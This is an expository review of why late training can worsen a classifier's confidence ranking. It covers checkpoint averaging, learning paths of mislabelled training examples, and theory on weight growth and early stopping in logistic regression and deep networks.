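Fine-tuning a language model on new facts can make it lose answers it already had. Geifman and colleagues argue that late training also does less visible damage, to the network's confidence in predictions that stay correct. They found that as training goes on, confidence becomes less reliable for ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, and that this happens among the predictions the network is most sure of. This is a different problem from confidence being too high overall.

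### The most and least confident test images

In one study, researchers trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 for 250 epochs and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. They followed its predictions on 10,000 images it had not trained on, about 29% of which the finished network misclassified. They sorted these images by the finished network's confidence, so "easy" here means high final confidence and "hard" means low final confidence, regardless of when the network learned the image.

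The network correctly classified the 100 highest-confidence images by about epoch 25, and its confidence in them levelled off near epoch 80. Its confidence in the 100 lowest-confidence images was still rising at the end of training.

To measure ranking quality, Geifman and colleagues used larger groups: the 5,000 images with the highest final confidence and the 5,000 with the lowest. They computed every checkpoint's E-AURC, which is zero for a perfect ranking, on each half. On the more confident half, the ranking improved until about epoch 130 and then worsened almost continuously, leaving the finished network among the worst checkpoints. On the less confident half, the ranking improved throughout, and the finished network was the best. They saw the same pattern on their other datasets but did not publish those curves.

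On CIFAR-100, the network was wrong on about 6% of the more confident half of its predictions, or roughly 300 of 5,000. The ranking quality of this half depends on where those errors rank in confidence among the 4,700 correct predictions. A general rise in confidence that keeps the order cannot worsen the ranking, because that requires some errors to overtake correct predictions.

Geifman and colleagues explain the decline as a side effect of fitting hard points. In their account, the network quickly reaches reliable confidence for easy points early in training. Later, the optimization concentrates on hard points, whose loss is still large, and the weight changes that fit them make the confidence estimates for easy points worse. They compare this to overfitting. Hard examples do come to dominate late updates, but the claim that those updates disturb the ranking of easy test images needs separate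 evidence.

### Choosing or averaging checkpoints

If earlier checkpoints estimate confidence better for easy images, using those estimates should help. Geifman and colleagues developed two ways to do this. Both keep the finished network's predicted class and replace only the confidence, so accuracy stays the same and any fall in E-AURC comes from a better ranking.

Pointwise early stopping chooses a checkpoint for each group of images. It needs labelled images that the network has not trained on, and it works as follows:

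1. Take the third of the images in which the finished network is least confident.
2. Find the checkpoint that ranks this group best, measured by its confidence in the finished network's answers. Store it together with the highest confidence it gives to any image in the group.
3. Remove the group. Use the stored checkpoint to pick the least confident images among the rest, and repeat until none are left.

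For a new image, the method goes through the stored checkpoints in order and stops at the first one whose confidence is at or below its stored limit. That checkpoint determines the image's group. The image's score is the group number plus the checkpoint's confidence, so every image in a higher group ranks above every image in a lower one. The researchers fitted the method on 70% of the validation images and tested it on the other 30%, using ten random splits.

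Averaged early stopping needs no extra labels. It averages the probability of the finished network's answer ŷ over k checkpoints, evenly spaced from 40% of the way through training to the end:

confidence(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ pᵢ(ŷ | x)

On CIFAR-100 the average covers epochs 100 to 250. Suppose the finished network gives two images a confidence of 0.99. If it gave the first image 0.99 at all 30 checkpoints, that image's average is 0.99. If it gave the second image 0.30 at the first 20 checkpoints and 0.99 at the last ten, that image's average is 0.53. The average therefore reflects both the final confidence and, roughly, how early the network learned to give that answer.

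The table shows E-AURC multiplied by 1,000, with the softmax probability as confidence.

| Dataset | Finished network | Average of 30 checkpoints | Reduction from averaging | Reduction from pointwise early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.78 | 4.49 | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.97 | 39.90 | 21.7% | 18.2% |
| SVHN | 4.24 | 3.77 | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.68 | 96.09 | 3.6% | 2.3% |

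The researchers also applied averaging to three other confidence measures. With 30 checkpoints, averaging improved the ranking in all 14 combinations of dataset and measure, but with ten checkpoints it made the ranking worse in three.

With the softmax probability, the improvement was large only on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the researchers used a fairly small network, ResNet-18, and trained it for 90 epochs, so it probably left many of the 1.3 million training images unfitted. If fitting hard examples causes the damage, there would have been less to repair. This is a guess, and the ImageNet result could equally mean that the effect matters little on large datasets.

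Averaging still helped after the researchers corrected for overall overconfidence. They used Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from confidence to the probability of being right and keeps the order of the predictions. They fitted it separately to the finished network's confidences and to the averaged ones. On CIFAR-100, the log loss after correction was 0.539 for the finished network and 0.430 for the average. The correction had already removed most of the overall overconfidence in both cases, so overconfidence can't explain the difference.

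### What selection and noise can explain

Geifman and colleagues chose their groups by the finished network's confidence, which puts that network at a disadvantage. To see why, suppose a network is right about 700 of 1,000 images and wrong about 300. At each of two checkpoints, one early and one late, it gives high confidence to a random 80% of its correct predictions and a random 20% of its errors. The two checkpoints are equally good at assigning confidence, but their mistakes in doing so are independent.

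| Confidence at the early checkpoint | Confidence at the late checkpoint | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 448 | 12 | 2.6% |
| Low | High | 112 | 48 | 30% |
| High | Low | 112 | 48 | 30% |
| Low | Low | 28 | 192 | 87% |

The late checkpoint gave high confidence to 620 images, so its confidence can't rank them. The early checkpoint separates the same images into a group with 2.6% errors and one with 30%. The early checkpoint therefore looks much better on these "easy" images, although it is no better overall.

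Real checkpoints share much of their random variation, especially when they are close together. In this experiment the learning rate fell by half every 20 epochs, from 0.1 to about 0.00002, so the last checkpoints must have been nearly identical. They would all have had nearly the same disadvantage as the finished network, while earlier checkpoints would have had a smaller one. On a plot, this would look like a gradual decline towards the end of training.

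But selection doesn't explain the whole pattern. In the example, the early checkpoint also does better on images to which the late one gives low confidence, whereas in the experiment the finished network was best on the less confident half. Real progress on hard images may have outweighed the selection effect on that half. Rising accuracy may have contributed too, because the researchers seem to have scored each checkpoint on its own errors, and E-AURC depends partly on accuracy. A fairer test would be to choose the easy images without using the finished network, for example by a separately trained network's confidence, and see whether their ranking still gets worse after epoch 130.

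The success of averaging is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the example, a randomly chosen correct prediction ranks above a randomly chosen error with probability 0.80 at either checkpoint, counting ties as half. Averaging the two checkpoints raises the probability to 0.90, although neither has better information than the other, because averaging cancels random mistakes. Pointwise early stopping also combines checkpoints, though not by averaging. It uses one to sort images into groups and another to rank them within a group, which would help in the example for the same reason.

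Geifman and colleagues' results show that averaging can help a lot even without early checkpoints. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of five finished networks had an E-AURC of 34.73, which was 32% lower than a single network's and also lower than the result of averaging 30 checkpoints. Part of this improvement may come from the ensemble's higher accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot likewise found that ensembles of five networks ranked predictions best among the methods they compared on CIFAR-100, for all three architectures. When Geifman and colleagues also averaged over earlier checkpoints of the ensemble, E-AURC fell by a further 11.5%, about half of the relative gain for a single network. If checkpoint averaging works partly by cancelling noise, it should help an ensemble less, since the ensemble has already cancelled some. The remaining gain could come from better early estimates or from more averaging.

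The study also did not isolate the cause of the decline. After epoch 130, the network fits more of its hard training examples while its class scores keep changing and the learning rate falls by a factor of 64. To separate these possible causes, someone would have to remove the hard examples from the last 120 epochs, keep everything else the same, and check whether the ranking of easy images still gets worse.

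The pattern also depends on how one measures confidence. Geifman and colleagues repeated the measurement with Monte Carlo dropout, which makes many predictions with random units switched off and measures how much they vary. The decline on the easy half was much weaker. They also tried a measure based on the distances to the nearest training images in one of the network's inner layers. Late in training, these confidence estimates got only slightly worse on the easy half but much worse on the hard half, which is the opposite of the main result. So late updates specifically harm confidence estimates for easy points mainly when confidence is the softmax probability.

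### Later studies of ranking

Later studies have tested parts of the claim on whole test sets instead of easy and hard halves. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and measured AUROC, the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random error. In the last phase of training, accuracy kept rising while AUROC fell, which they call reliable overfitting. They report the same pattern for other networks and datasets.

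This is independent evidence that ranking can get worse late in training, and it doesn't depend on how anyone chose the easy images. But AUROC can fall without any damage to confidence if the network first corrects its low-confidence errors, which are easy to detect, and the confident errors remain. Higher accuracy doesn't always lower AUROC. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) compares 523 ImageNet classifiers and finds a rank correlation of only 0.03 between accuracy and AUROC. But it compares different finished classifiers, so it can't rule out the effect within a single training run.

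Zhu and colleagues connect good ranking with flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. They reason that if it takes a large change in the weights to make a correct prediction wrong, the correct class probably scores well above the others. They tested two methods that find flatter regions. Sharpness-aware minimization lowered the ResNet-110's E-AURC (again multiplied by 1,000) from 7.87 to 3.54 on CIFAR-10 and from 49.71 to 40.39 on CIFAR-100. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints lowered it to 4.02 on CIFAR-10, even though accuracy fell slightly, from 94.3% to 94.1%. Because sharpness-aware minimization uses only the final weights, its result shows that a network trained to the end can rank its predictions well without help from earlier checkpoints.

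Other researchers have found that checkpoints contain useful information without relying on early confidence. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, recorded at which checkpoints a network's predicted class for a test image differed from its final one. If t is the fraction of training completed at such a checkpoint, the image's score is the average of

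v(t) = 1 − t^0.05

over all the checkpoints that disagree, and the network answers if the score is high enough. It always answers if no checkpoint disagrees. A disagreement 10% of the way through training contributes 0.109 and one at 90% only 0.005. An image with just the early disagreement scores 0.109, and an image with both scores 0.057, so late changes of mind count heavily against an answer.

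On CIFAR-10, a network could answer 79.1% of the images with an error rate of about 1% when it used its final confidence, and 86.4% when it used the disagreement score. The predicted class usually settled early for test images the network got right, but often kept changing until late in training for those it got wrong. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that ten checkpoints are enough when the network has to answer most inputs, and that 25 to 50 work well whatever share it has to answer. These results support keeping checkpoints, but they don't show that any early checkpoint ranks predictions better than the finished network, because the method measures how stable the answer was during training, not how confident the network was at any one time.

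In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) offer a rival explanation of why combining checkpoints helps. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, about 40% of which were wrong. The test error of single checkpoints was lowest near epoch 5 and rose until epoch 50. Over the same period, the test error kept falling for a network that used the average weights of all checkpoints so far. Mislabelled training images also changed predicted class between consecutive epochs about twice as often as correctly labelled ones. Ranjan and colleagues conclude that a network keeps learning useful patterns late in training, while it memorizes wrong labels in an unstable way. Averaging keeps the patterns and cancels much of the memorization.

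On this account, late checkpoints are worth including in the average, and their individual weaknesses partly cancel out. That would explain why averaging over epochs 100 to 250 helped Geifman and colleagues, although many of those checkpoints ranked easy images badly. Ranjan and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on conversations, but they measured error and loss, not ranking. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, choosing the stopping point by the averaged network's performance made no real difference to its test error (9.10% instead of 9.09%).

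Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, challenge the idea that the finished network has lost the information at all. They studied classifiers whose confidence ranks predictions much worse than their accuracy would suggest. Their remedy uses only the final class scores z:

confidence = maxₖ zₖ / ‖z‖ₚ, where ‖z‖ₚ = (Σₖ |zₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Two predictions with class scores of (12, 9, 0) and (4, 1, 1) have softmax confidences of 0.95 and 0.91. After the scores are normalized with p = 2, the highest are 0.80 and 0.94, so the order reverses. In the first prediction, the second-highest score is three quarters of the highest, and the softmax confidence is high only because the scores are on a large scale. Cattelan and Silva found that normalization completely fixed many classifiers' poor ranking of their predictions, after which ranking performance depended almost entirely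 on accuracy.

They did not follow networks through training, so they may have fixed a different problem from the one Geifman and colleagues observed. Their result still suggests a simple check, which is to normalize the scores of the final VGG-16. If this restored the ranking from epoch 130, then late training would have distorted the confidence scores but left the underlying information intact. The weaker decline with Monte Carlo dropout also suggests this explanation.

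### The learning path of a hard training example

All of these studies examined test images, but the late updates come from training examples. In *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022) tracked the class probabilities that a network gives to individual training examples throughout training. They call this sequence of probabilities an example's learning path.

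Ren and colleagues compared each path with the true class probabilities, which are how likely each label is for a given input. For a blurred photograph, these might be 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". A dataset usually contains only one label per photograph, so training treats that label as certain. They define an example's difficulty as the distance between its recorded label and its true class probabilities. The blurred photograph has a difficulty of 0.42 if its label is "cat" and 0.99 if it is "dog". Ambiguous and mislabelled examples are hard by this definition, but a rare, clear image with the right label is easy even if the network learns it late.

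True class probabilities are unknown for natural images, so the researchers first used artificial data. They drew points from three overlapping clouds in 30 dimensions, which let them calculate the probabilities exactly. They then trained a small network on 5,000 of the points. With three classes, a learning path can be drawn inside a triangle where each corner represents complete certainty in one class.

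Easy points moved quickly to the corner of their label. Points of medium difficulty drifted slightly towards their true probabilities on the way. Hard points first approached their true probabilities, then turned and moved to the corner of their recorded label, a path Ren and colleagues call a zig-zag. When validation accuracy was highest, most predictions on the training set were close to the true probabilities. By the end of training, the network had nearly memorized the labels.

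To check that these paths were typical, they added up each class's probability over the whole of training for each example, and took the highest total among the classes other than its label. Harder examples had higher totals.

The point where a path turns also matters for calibration. Ren and colleagues trained 200 networks on versions of the artificial data whose training targets were the true probabilities with different amounts of noise added. Networks trained on targets closer to the true probabilities tended to be more accurate on new points (the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.93) and to have a lower ECE (0.90 between distance and ECE). So midway through training, the network's own outputs for hard examples can be better targets than the recorded labels.

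### Why the path turns

When the network takes a small step with learning rate η on a training example x′ with label y′, its probabilities for another example x change by approximately

Δp(x) ≈ η × A(x) × K(x, x′) × (y′ − p(x′))

Here K is the tangent kernel, A is a normalization that shrinks as the prediction for x approaches certainty, and the last factor is the error on x′.

A hard example's own update, once per epoch, therefore moves its prediction towards its recorded label, while updates from other training examples, mostly similar ones, also move it. If similar inputs have similar true probabilities, their labels average out close to the hard example's true probabilities, so their combined updates move its prediction towards those probabilities. Early in training, every example has a large error, and even a few similar examples can outweigh the hard example's own label. As the network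 fits the similar examples, their errors shrink and their updates have less effect. The hard example's own error is still large, so its own update now has the larger effect and moves the prediction towards its label.

The linear model with shared and private features shows when the turn happens. Suppose 20 examples share a common feature, and each also has a private one. Nineteen have the label 1, and one has the label −1. With squared loss and very small steps, the prediction for the odd example is

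f(t) = −1 − 0.9 exp(−21t/20) + 1.9 exp(−t/20)

The network's output on the odd example starts at 0 and rises towards its neighbours' label, reaching 0.61 at t = 2.3. It then falls, passing zero at t = 12.8 and ending at −1. At the peak, each of the 19 neighbours still has an error of 0.17, and the odd example has an error of 1.61. The odd example has two features and shares only one with each neighbour, so its own error affects its output twice as strongly as the same error on a neighbour would. The neighbours' pull is therefore 19 × 0.17 and the odd example's opposing pull is 2 × 1.61, both about 3.2.

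| Time t | Error of each neighbour | Prediction for the odd example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2.3 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| 12.8 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.005 | −0.91 |

Similarity stays fixed in this model, so the shrinking errors alone cause the turn. In a real network, the kernel changes during training and could also contribute to the turn. Ren later measured the kernel on handwritten digits and found it relatively stable, which suggests that the errors matter more in real networks as well.

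Maini and colleagues also found more direct evidence of the influence of similar examples. Their networks soon forgot wrong labels once training continued on other images, as one would expect if similar images had been counteracting those labels throughout training. Neither experiment measured both influences on the same natural image, so this account of the balance between them is derived for linear models but only plausible for deep networks.

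According to this account, using mid-training predictions should help only if most of the similar examples have reliable labels. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with up to 80% wrong labels, Ren and colleagues found that the benefit disappeared at very high noise levels.

### Learning paths on natural images

On CIFAR-10, the paths are much harder to see. Ren and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and recorded its predictions after every batch. The path of an easy image went straight to its label. The predictions for a hard image jumped around almost the whole triangle, probably because of the high learning rate early in training and the more complex network. A moving average of these predictions revealed the zig-zag, first approaching what seemed to be the true class and then turning towards the wrong label.

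To test this on more images, Ren and colleagues changed the labels of 1,000 of the 50,000 training images. An untrained network picks the original class for about 10% of these 1,000 by chance. When validation accuracy peaked, the network predicted the original class for about 70%, and the moving average did so for more than 80%. By epoch 400 the network had memorized all the wrong labels. Liu and colleagues had already seen the same two phases with 40% wrong labels, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this earlier study asked almost the same question.

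They also used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that many people have labelled, and treated the share of people choosing each class as an estimate of its true probability. Before the network began to overfit, the moving average was closer to these shares than the current prediction was. The difference was small on average but larger for the hardest images. This is the most relevant result for ambiguous images because nobody had altered the labels.

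The researchers then trained new networks on the averaged predictions instead of the recorded labels, a form of knowledge distillation. They updated each image's average once per epoch, with a weight of 0.05 for the newest prediction. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the accuracies were:

| Training targets | No labels changed | 20% of labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 57.0% | 30.5% |
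| Predictions of a network stopped early | 58.6% | 36.6% |
| Averaged predictions | 59.3% | 40.8% |

The advantage over a single early checkpoint comes from averaging, as in the work on selective prediction. Even near the network's best point, its prediction for a hard image can change a lot from one epoch to the next, so a checkpoint that is good overall can give poor predictions for many individual images.

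In a 2025 thesis, Ren also presents learning paths for CIFAR-100 and for a recurrent network that classifies news articles, and applies the same analysis to fine-tuning language models. The analysis isn't specific to images, because it needs only a gradient, a measure of similarity and an error for each example.

### From hard training examples to easy test images

Ren and colleagues observed hard training examples, and Geifman and colleagues observed easy test images, but the same process could produce both results. Late in training, an update that pushes the network's output on a hard example towards the recorded label also changes its output on similar test images.

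Suppose a training photograph of a dog is labeled "cat". As the network memorizes this label, it becomes slightly less confident about a test photograph of a similar dog, even if it still predicts "dog". The same updates may make it more confident about a test photograph of a fox that it mistakes for a cat. Many confident predictions have nearly equal confidence, so small shifts can be enough to rank the fox above the dog. The easy training photographs of dogs do little to prevent this, because their influence on the updates is proportional to their own errors, which barely change when the probability of "dog" falls from 0.998 to 0.995.

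Neither study tested this connection. One could test it by taking test images with equal confidence at epoch 130 and comparing those that resemble late-fitted training examples with those that don't. If the explanation is right, confidence should change more in the first group, and most of the overtaking should happen in that group.

The two studies define "hard" differently, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Ren and colleagues found that predictions for hard training examples move away from the true probabilities late in training, while Geifman and colleagues found that ranking among hard test images improves until the end. A test image with low final confidence may be an unusual view of its class. Many training images that a network learns late are also unusual but correctly labelled, as Jiang and colleagues found when they removed low-scoring images from SVHN. Fitting those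 images helps the network with similar test images. Fitting a wrong label does harm, and so can becoming certain about an ambiguous image. Late training does all of this at once, so whether ranking improves in some part of the test set should depend on which kinds of late-learned example resemble the images there.

This would also make the decline on easy images worse in datasets with more wrong labels. Ranjan and colleagues' results fit that prediction for error and loss. Testing it for ranking would require the same images with cleaner and noisier labels, which the several sets of human labels for CIFAR-10 already provide.

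## Theory: why confidence keeps rising after the training set is fitted

Confidence keeps rising even after a network has fitted its last hard example. At that point its training accuracy can't improve any further, but its loss can. For an example with label c, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = log(1 + Σₖ exp(−(z_c − zₖ)))

where the sum runs over the other classes. When the network classifies the example correctly, every gap z_c − zₖ is positive, so larger scores make every term smaller. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that for any classifier with perfect training accuracy, multiplying all scores by a number above one lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite size of the scores.

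### Weight growth and the largest-margin direction

The clearest results concern logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes that computes a score w·x from the weights w and the input x. With labels y of +1 and −1, the margin is y(w·x), and the probability of the correct label is 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)). A training set is linearly separable if some w gives every example a positive margin. Doubling the weights doubles every margin without moving the boundary between the classes. The predicted class therefore depends only on the direction of w, and changing its length, or norm, affects only the classifier's confidence.

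Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on separable data the norm grows without limit while the direction settles. With a small enough learning rate, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples, so ŵ is called the largest-margin separator. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets.

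The margin grows logarithmically because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. For one example whose only feature equals 1, the error at a large margin is about exp(−w), where w is the weight. The weight then follows dw/dt = exp(−w), so if it starts at zero, it grows as w = log(1 + t). Each further unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

The same exponential determines the direction of the weights. Suppose one training example has a margin of 2 and another 0.2. Their errors are 0.119 and 0.450, so the second has 3.8 times as much influence on the update if their features are equally strong. Once the weights have grown fivefold, the margins are 10 and 1, the errors are 0.000045 and 0.269, and the second example has about 5,900 times as much influence. Eventually, only the examples with the smallest margins affect the direction.

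The direction changes very slowly. After t steps, the training loss falls as 1/t, but the distance from the largest-margin direction falls only as 1/log t, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends this result to large constant learning rates. The optimizer matters more than the learning rate. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam also fitted the training set but did not approach the largest-margin direction.

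### Scaling all scores by five

Suppose a classifier's scores grow fivefold while its boundary stays in place. Three test points show the effect:

| Test point | Margin before | Confidence | Loss | Margin after | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly correct | 2 | 0.881 | 0.13 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| Barely correct | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.31 |
| Misclassified | −1 | 0.731 | 1.31 | −5 | 0.993 | 5.01 |

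The confidence for the misclassified point is in the wrong class. Accuracy stays at two out of three, but average confidence rises from 0.72 to 0.91. Average loss rises from 0.68 to 1.77 because the loss on the misclassified point increases far more than the losses on the other two decrease.

The ranking doesn't change, since the misclassified point has the second-highest confidence both times. (With more than two classes, a few predictions can change places in the ranking.) Growing scores can therefore explain overconfidence, but not the loss of ranking quality that Geifman and colleagues saw among easy images. That loss requires a change in the direction of the weights or in the network's features.

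The same growth improves calibration on the training set. Morosini and colleagues explain the difference from the test set by noting that cross-entropy does nothing to raise the margins of misclassified test examples. They also derive a bound on ECE from the margins.

Soudry and colleagues saw the effect on test loss in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs:

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
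|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 1.2% | 10.4% | 0.55 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The network made fewer mistakes, but its validation loss more than doubled. If all the loss came from misclassified images, the average loss per mistake would have risen from 4.2 to 13.3. A loss of 4.2 corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of 1.5%, and a loss of 13.3 to a probability of about two in a million.

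Growth in the last layer's norm can't explain the whole increase in validation loss. Multiplying all scores by a number c above one multiplies an example's loss by at most c. The norm roughly doubled, so scaling the last layer of the epoch-50 network by the same factor would have given a validation loss of at most about 1.05. The rest of the increase must come from other layers or from changes in the direction of the last layer's weights.

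For logistic regression, Soudry and colleagues proved that validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as log t if the largest-margin separator misclassifies even one validation example. They argue that this increase doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and they recommend using validation error to decide when to stop training. This is good advice for someone who needs only the predicted class, but the model does get worse for someone who relies on its probabilities.

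### How a change of direction affects the ranking

The slow turn towards the largest-margin direction can change the ranking even after the classifier has fitted every training example. For example, suppose a linear classifier has two weights and is trained on two examples, both labelled +1. The easy example, (2, 0), has a strong feature, and the hard example, (0, 0.5), has a weak one. The largest-margin solution is (0.5, 2), which gives both examples a margin of 1.

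With the logistic loss, very small steps and weights that start at zero, the margin u of the easy example and the margin v of the hard one follow

u + exp(u) = 1 + 4t

v + exp(v) = 1 + t/4

Both margins are positive from the first step. The classifier assigns two test points to class +1. The first is identical to the easy example, belongs to that class, and has score u. The second, (1, 0.5), belongs to the other class, so its score, u/2 + v, measures the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer.

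| Time t | w₂ / w₁ | Score of the correct prediction | Score of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.31 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 3.62 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 2.09 | 5.98 | 6.12 |
| 1,000 | 2.65 | 8.29 | 9.65 |

Confidence in the wrong prediction rises above confidence in the correct one before t = 100, although neither predicted class changes. If the true classes of the two test points were swapped, the same shift in confidence would improve the ranking. So the theory allows ranking to get worse late in training but doesn't predict that it will.

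The relative gap between easy and hard training examples also shrinks. The easy example's margin is about eleven times the hard one's at t = 1 and 1.5 times at t = 1,000, and the ratio keeps falling towards one. Late in training, the size of a margin is therefore a weaker sign of how easily the classifier learned the example. This could be one reason earlier checkpoints helped Geifman and colleagues rank easy images, but they did not measure changes in direction.

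### Stopping before convergence

Soudry and colleagues describe where the weights end up, but not whether the classifier's probabilities were better earlier in training. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) answers this for data with noisy labels. The inputs are Gaussian, and the true probability of each label follows a logistic model with unknown weights w\*. The classes overlap, so even the best classifier makes mistakes. But the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, so some boundary still separates the training set perfectly.

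They define calibration error as the average squared gap between the predicted and the true probability:

C(w) = average of (p(x) − P(y = 1 | x))²

This is stricter than ECE, because C is zero only if the predicted probability is right for each input.

Wu and colleagues proved that if gradient descent stops at the right time, its logistic risk (the average loss on new data) approaches the lowest possible value as the training set grows. C is at most half of the gap between the risk and that lowest value, so it approaches zero. Stopping early works because the training loss is already low while the weights are still small. At any stopping time, the weights resemble those from training with a matching penalty on large weights. Their norm is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of the penalized weights, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees.

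If gradient descent runs to convergence instead, the logistic risk grows without limit and C stays above a positive constant. As the norm grows, nearly every predicted probability approaches 0 or 1. If the true probability is 0.7, either extreme is wrong by at least 0.3, which contributes at least 0.09 to the average squared error. This would happen even if the weights pointed exactly in the direction of w\*. The classifier would then predict labels as accurately as possible and rank the examples perfectly, and dividing its scores by the right number would restore the true probabilities.

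The direction is usually wrong as well. Wu and colleagues studied a class of problems in which only a few input directions matter and the number of dimensions grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of examples. They proved that every classifier that fits all the training labels has an error rate above the best possible one by at least a constant times 1/√(log n). Halving this bound would take n⁴ examples, or a trillion instead of a thousand. Early stopping needs far fewer, because the number it requires grows only polynomially with the desired accuracy. Temperature scaling can't reduce this excess error, because error rates don't depend on the norm.

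They illustrated both effects in a simulation with 1,000 training examples in 2,000 dimensions. Only the first 100 dimensions affected the label, and the variance of dimension i was 1/i². With suitable early stopping, both the logistic risk and the error rate on new data were close to the best possible values. Both got worse as gradient descent approached interpolation. They did not measure calibration error in the simulation.

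These results apply only to linear models with Gaussian inputs, and the stopping time in the proofs depends on w\*, which nobody knows in practice. A practitioner would have to use validation data instead, which the proofs don't cover. The calibration guarantee also requires the true probabilities to follow the logistic model. Without this assumption, the bound on logistic risk can still hold, but it no longer ensures that the predicted probabilities are right.

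Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, studied a case where that assumption fails. Their data come from two overlapping Gaussian clouds, with some labels flipped at random. They stop training once the norm of the weights reaches four times that of the best classifier's weights. For several common types of input variance, they proved that the error rate of the stopped classifier approaches the optimum as fast as any method can achieve in the worst case. If the variances fall as 1/i², the excess error shrinks as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of training examples. For classifiers that fit every label, it can shrink no faster than 1/log n when the number of dimensions is about n log n. But this stopping rule also requires knowing the norm of the best classifier's weights in advance, and the result concerns error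 rates, not calibration.

### Extensions to deep networks

The scores also keep growing in many deep networks. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. Many standard L-layer networks without bias terms have this property. Once the training loss is low enough, the norm of the weights grows as (log t)^(1/L), so the scores grow roughly as log t, just as in logistic regression.

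Lyu and Li also show that the normalized margin, which is the smallest training margin divided by the norm of the weights to the power L, tends to rise. The direction of the weights approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing this margin, but that direction may not give the largest margin. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the normalized margin was still rising slowly after 10,000 epochs.

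*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The extended theory applies only after the training loss falls below a threshold that depends on the network. Neither paper gives a result about calibration on new data.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, measured this growth in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, their updates pointed increasingly in the direction that enlarges the scores without changing any prediction. In the output layer, the cosine similarity between the updates and that direction reached 0.9, where 1 would mean that the updates only enlarged the scores.

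They also found that 32-bit arithmetic limits this growth in practice. At that precision, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. So when the correct class's score exceeds all others by more than about 16, the computed loss is exactly zero and the correct class's score no longer receives a gradient.

If longer weights were the main cause of overconfidence, preventing updates from lengthening them should remove most of it. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, tested a method from Prieto and colleagues that removes the part of each layer's gradient that points along its current weights. The networks were ResNet-18s trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 20 runs per method:

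| | Ordinary SGD | Part along the weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 75.2% | 75.3% |
| Average confidence | 0.920 | 0.914 |
| Test loss | 1.26 | 1.19 |
| ECE | 0.168 | 0.161 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Final weight norm | 79.69 | 79.72 |

The method lowered confidence only slightly, and the difference in ECE was not statistically significant. In a larger network, ECE fell more clearly, from 0.14 to 0.12. Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error with either method, so the scores were too large in both cases. But the final weight norms were almost the same with both methods. A network can also enlarge its scores by changing its features, for example by aligning them more closely with the last layer's weights. Both methods used weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and may have kept the norms similar, so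 the experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect in networks trained without it.

The calibration result for early stopping extends to neural networks. In *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) proved that the predicted probabilities of a network with one hidden layer can approach the true ones for almost any distribution of inputs and labels, given enough data, a wide enough network and a suitable stopping time. The proof trains only the first layer and keeps its weights close to their starting values. It also doesn't show that stopping is necessary. They showed only that with one-dimensional inputs and noisy labels, classifiers that fit every label and behave simply between training points can't reach the best possible error rate.

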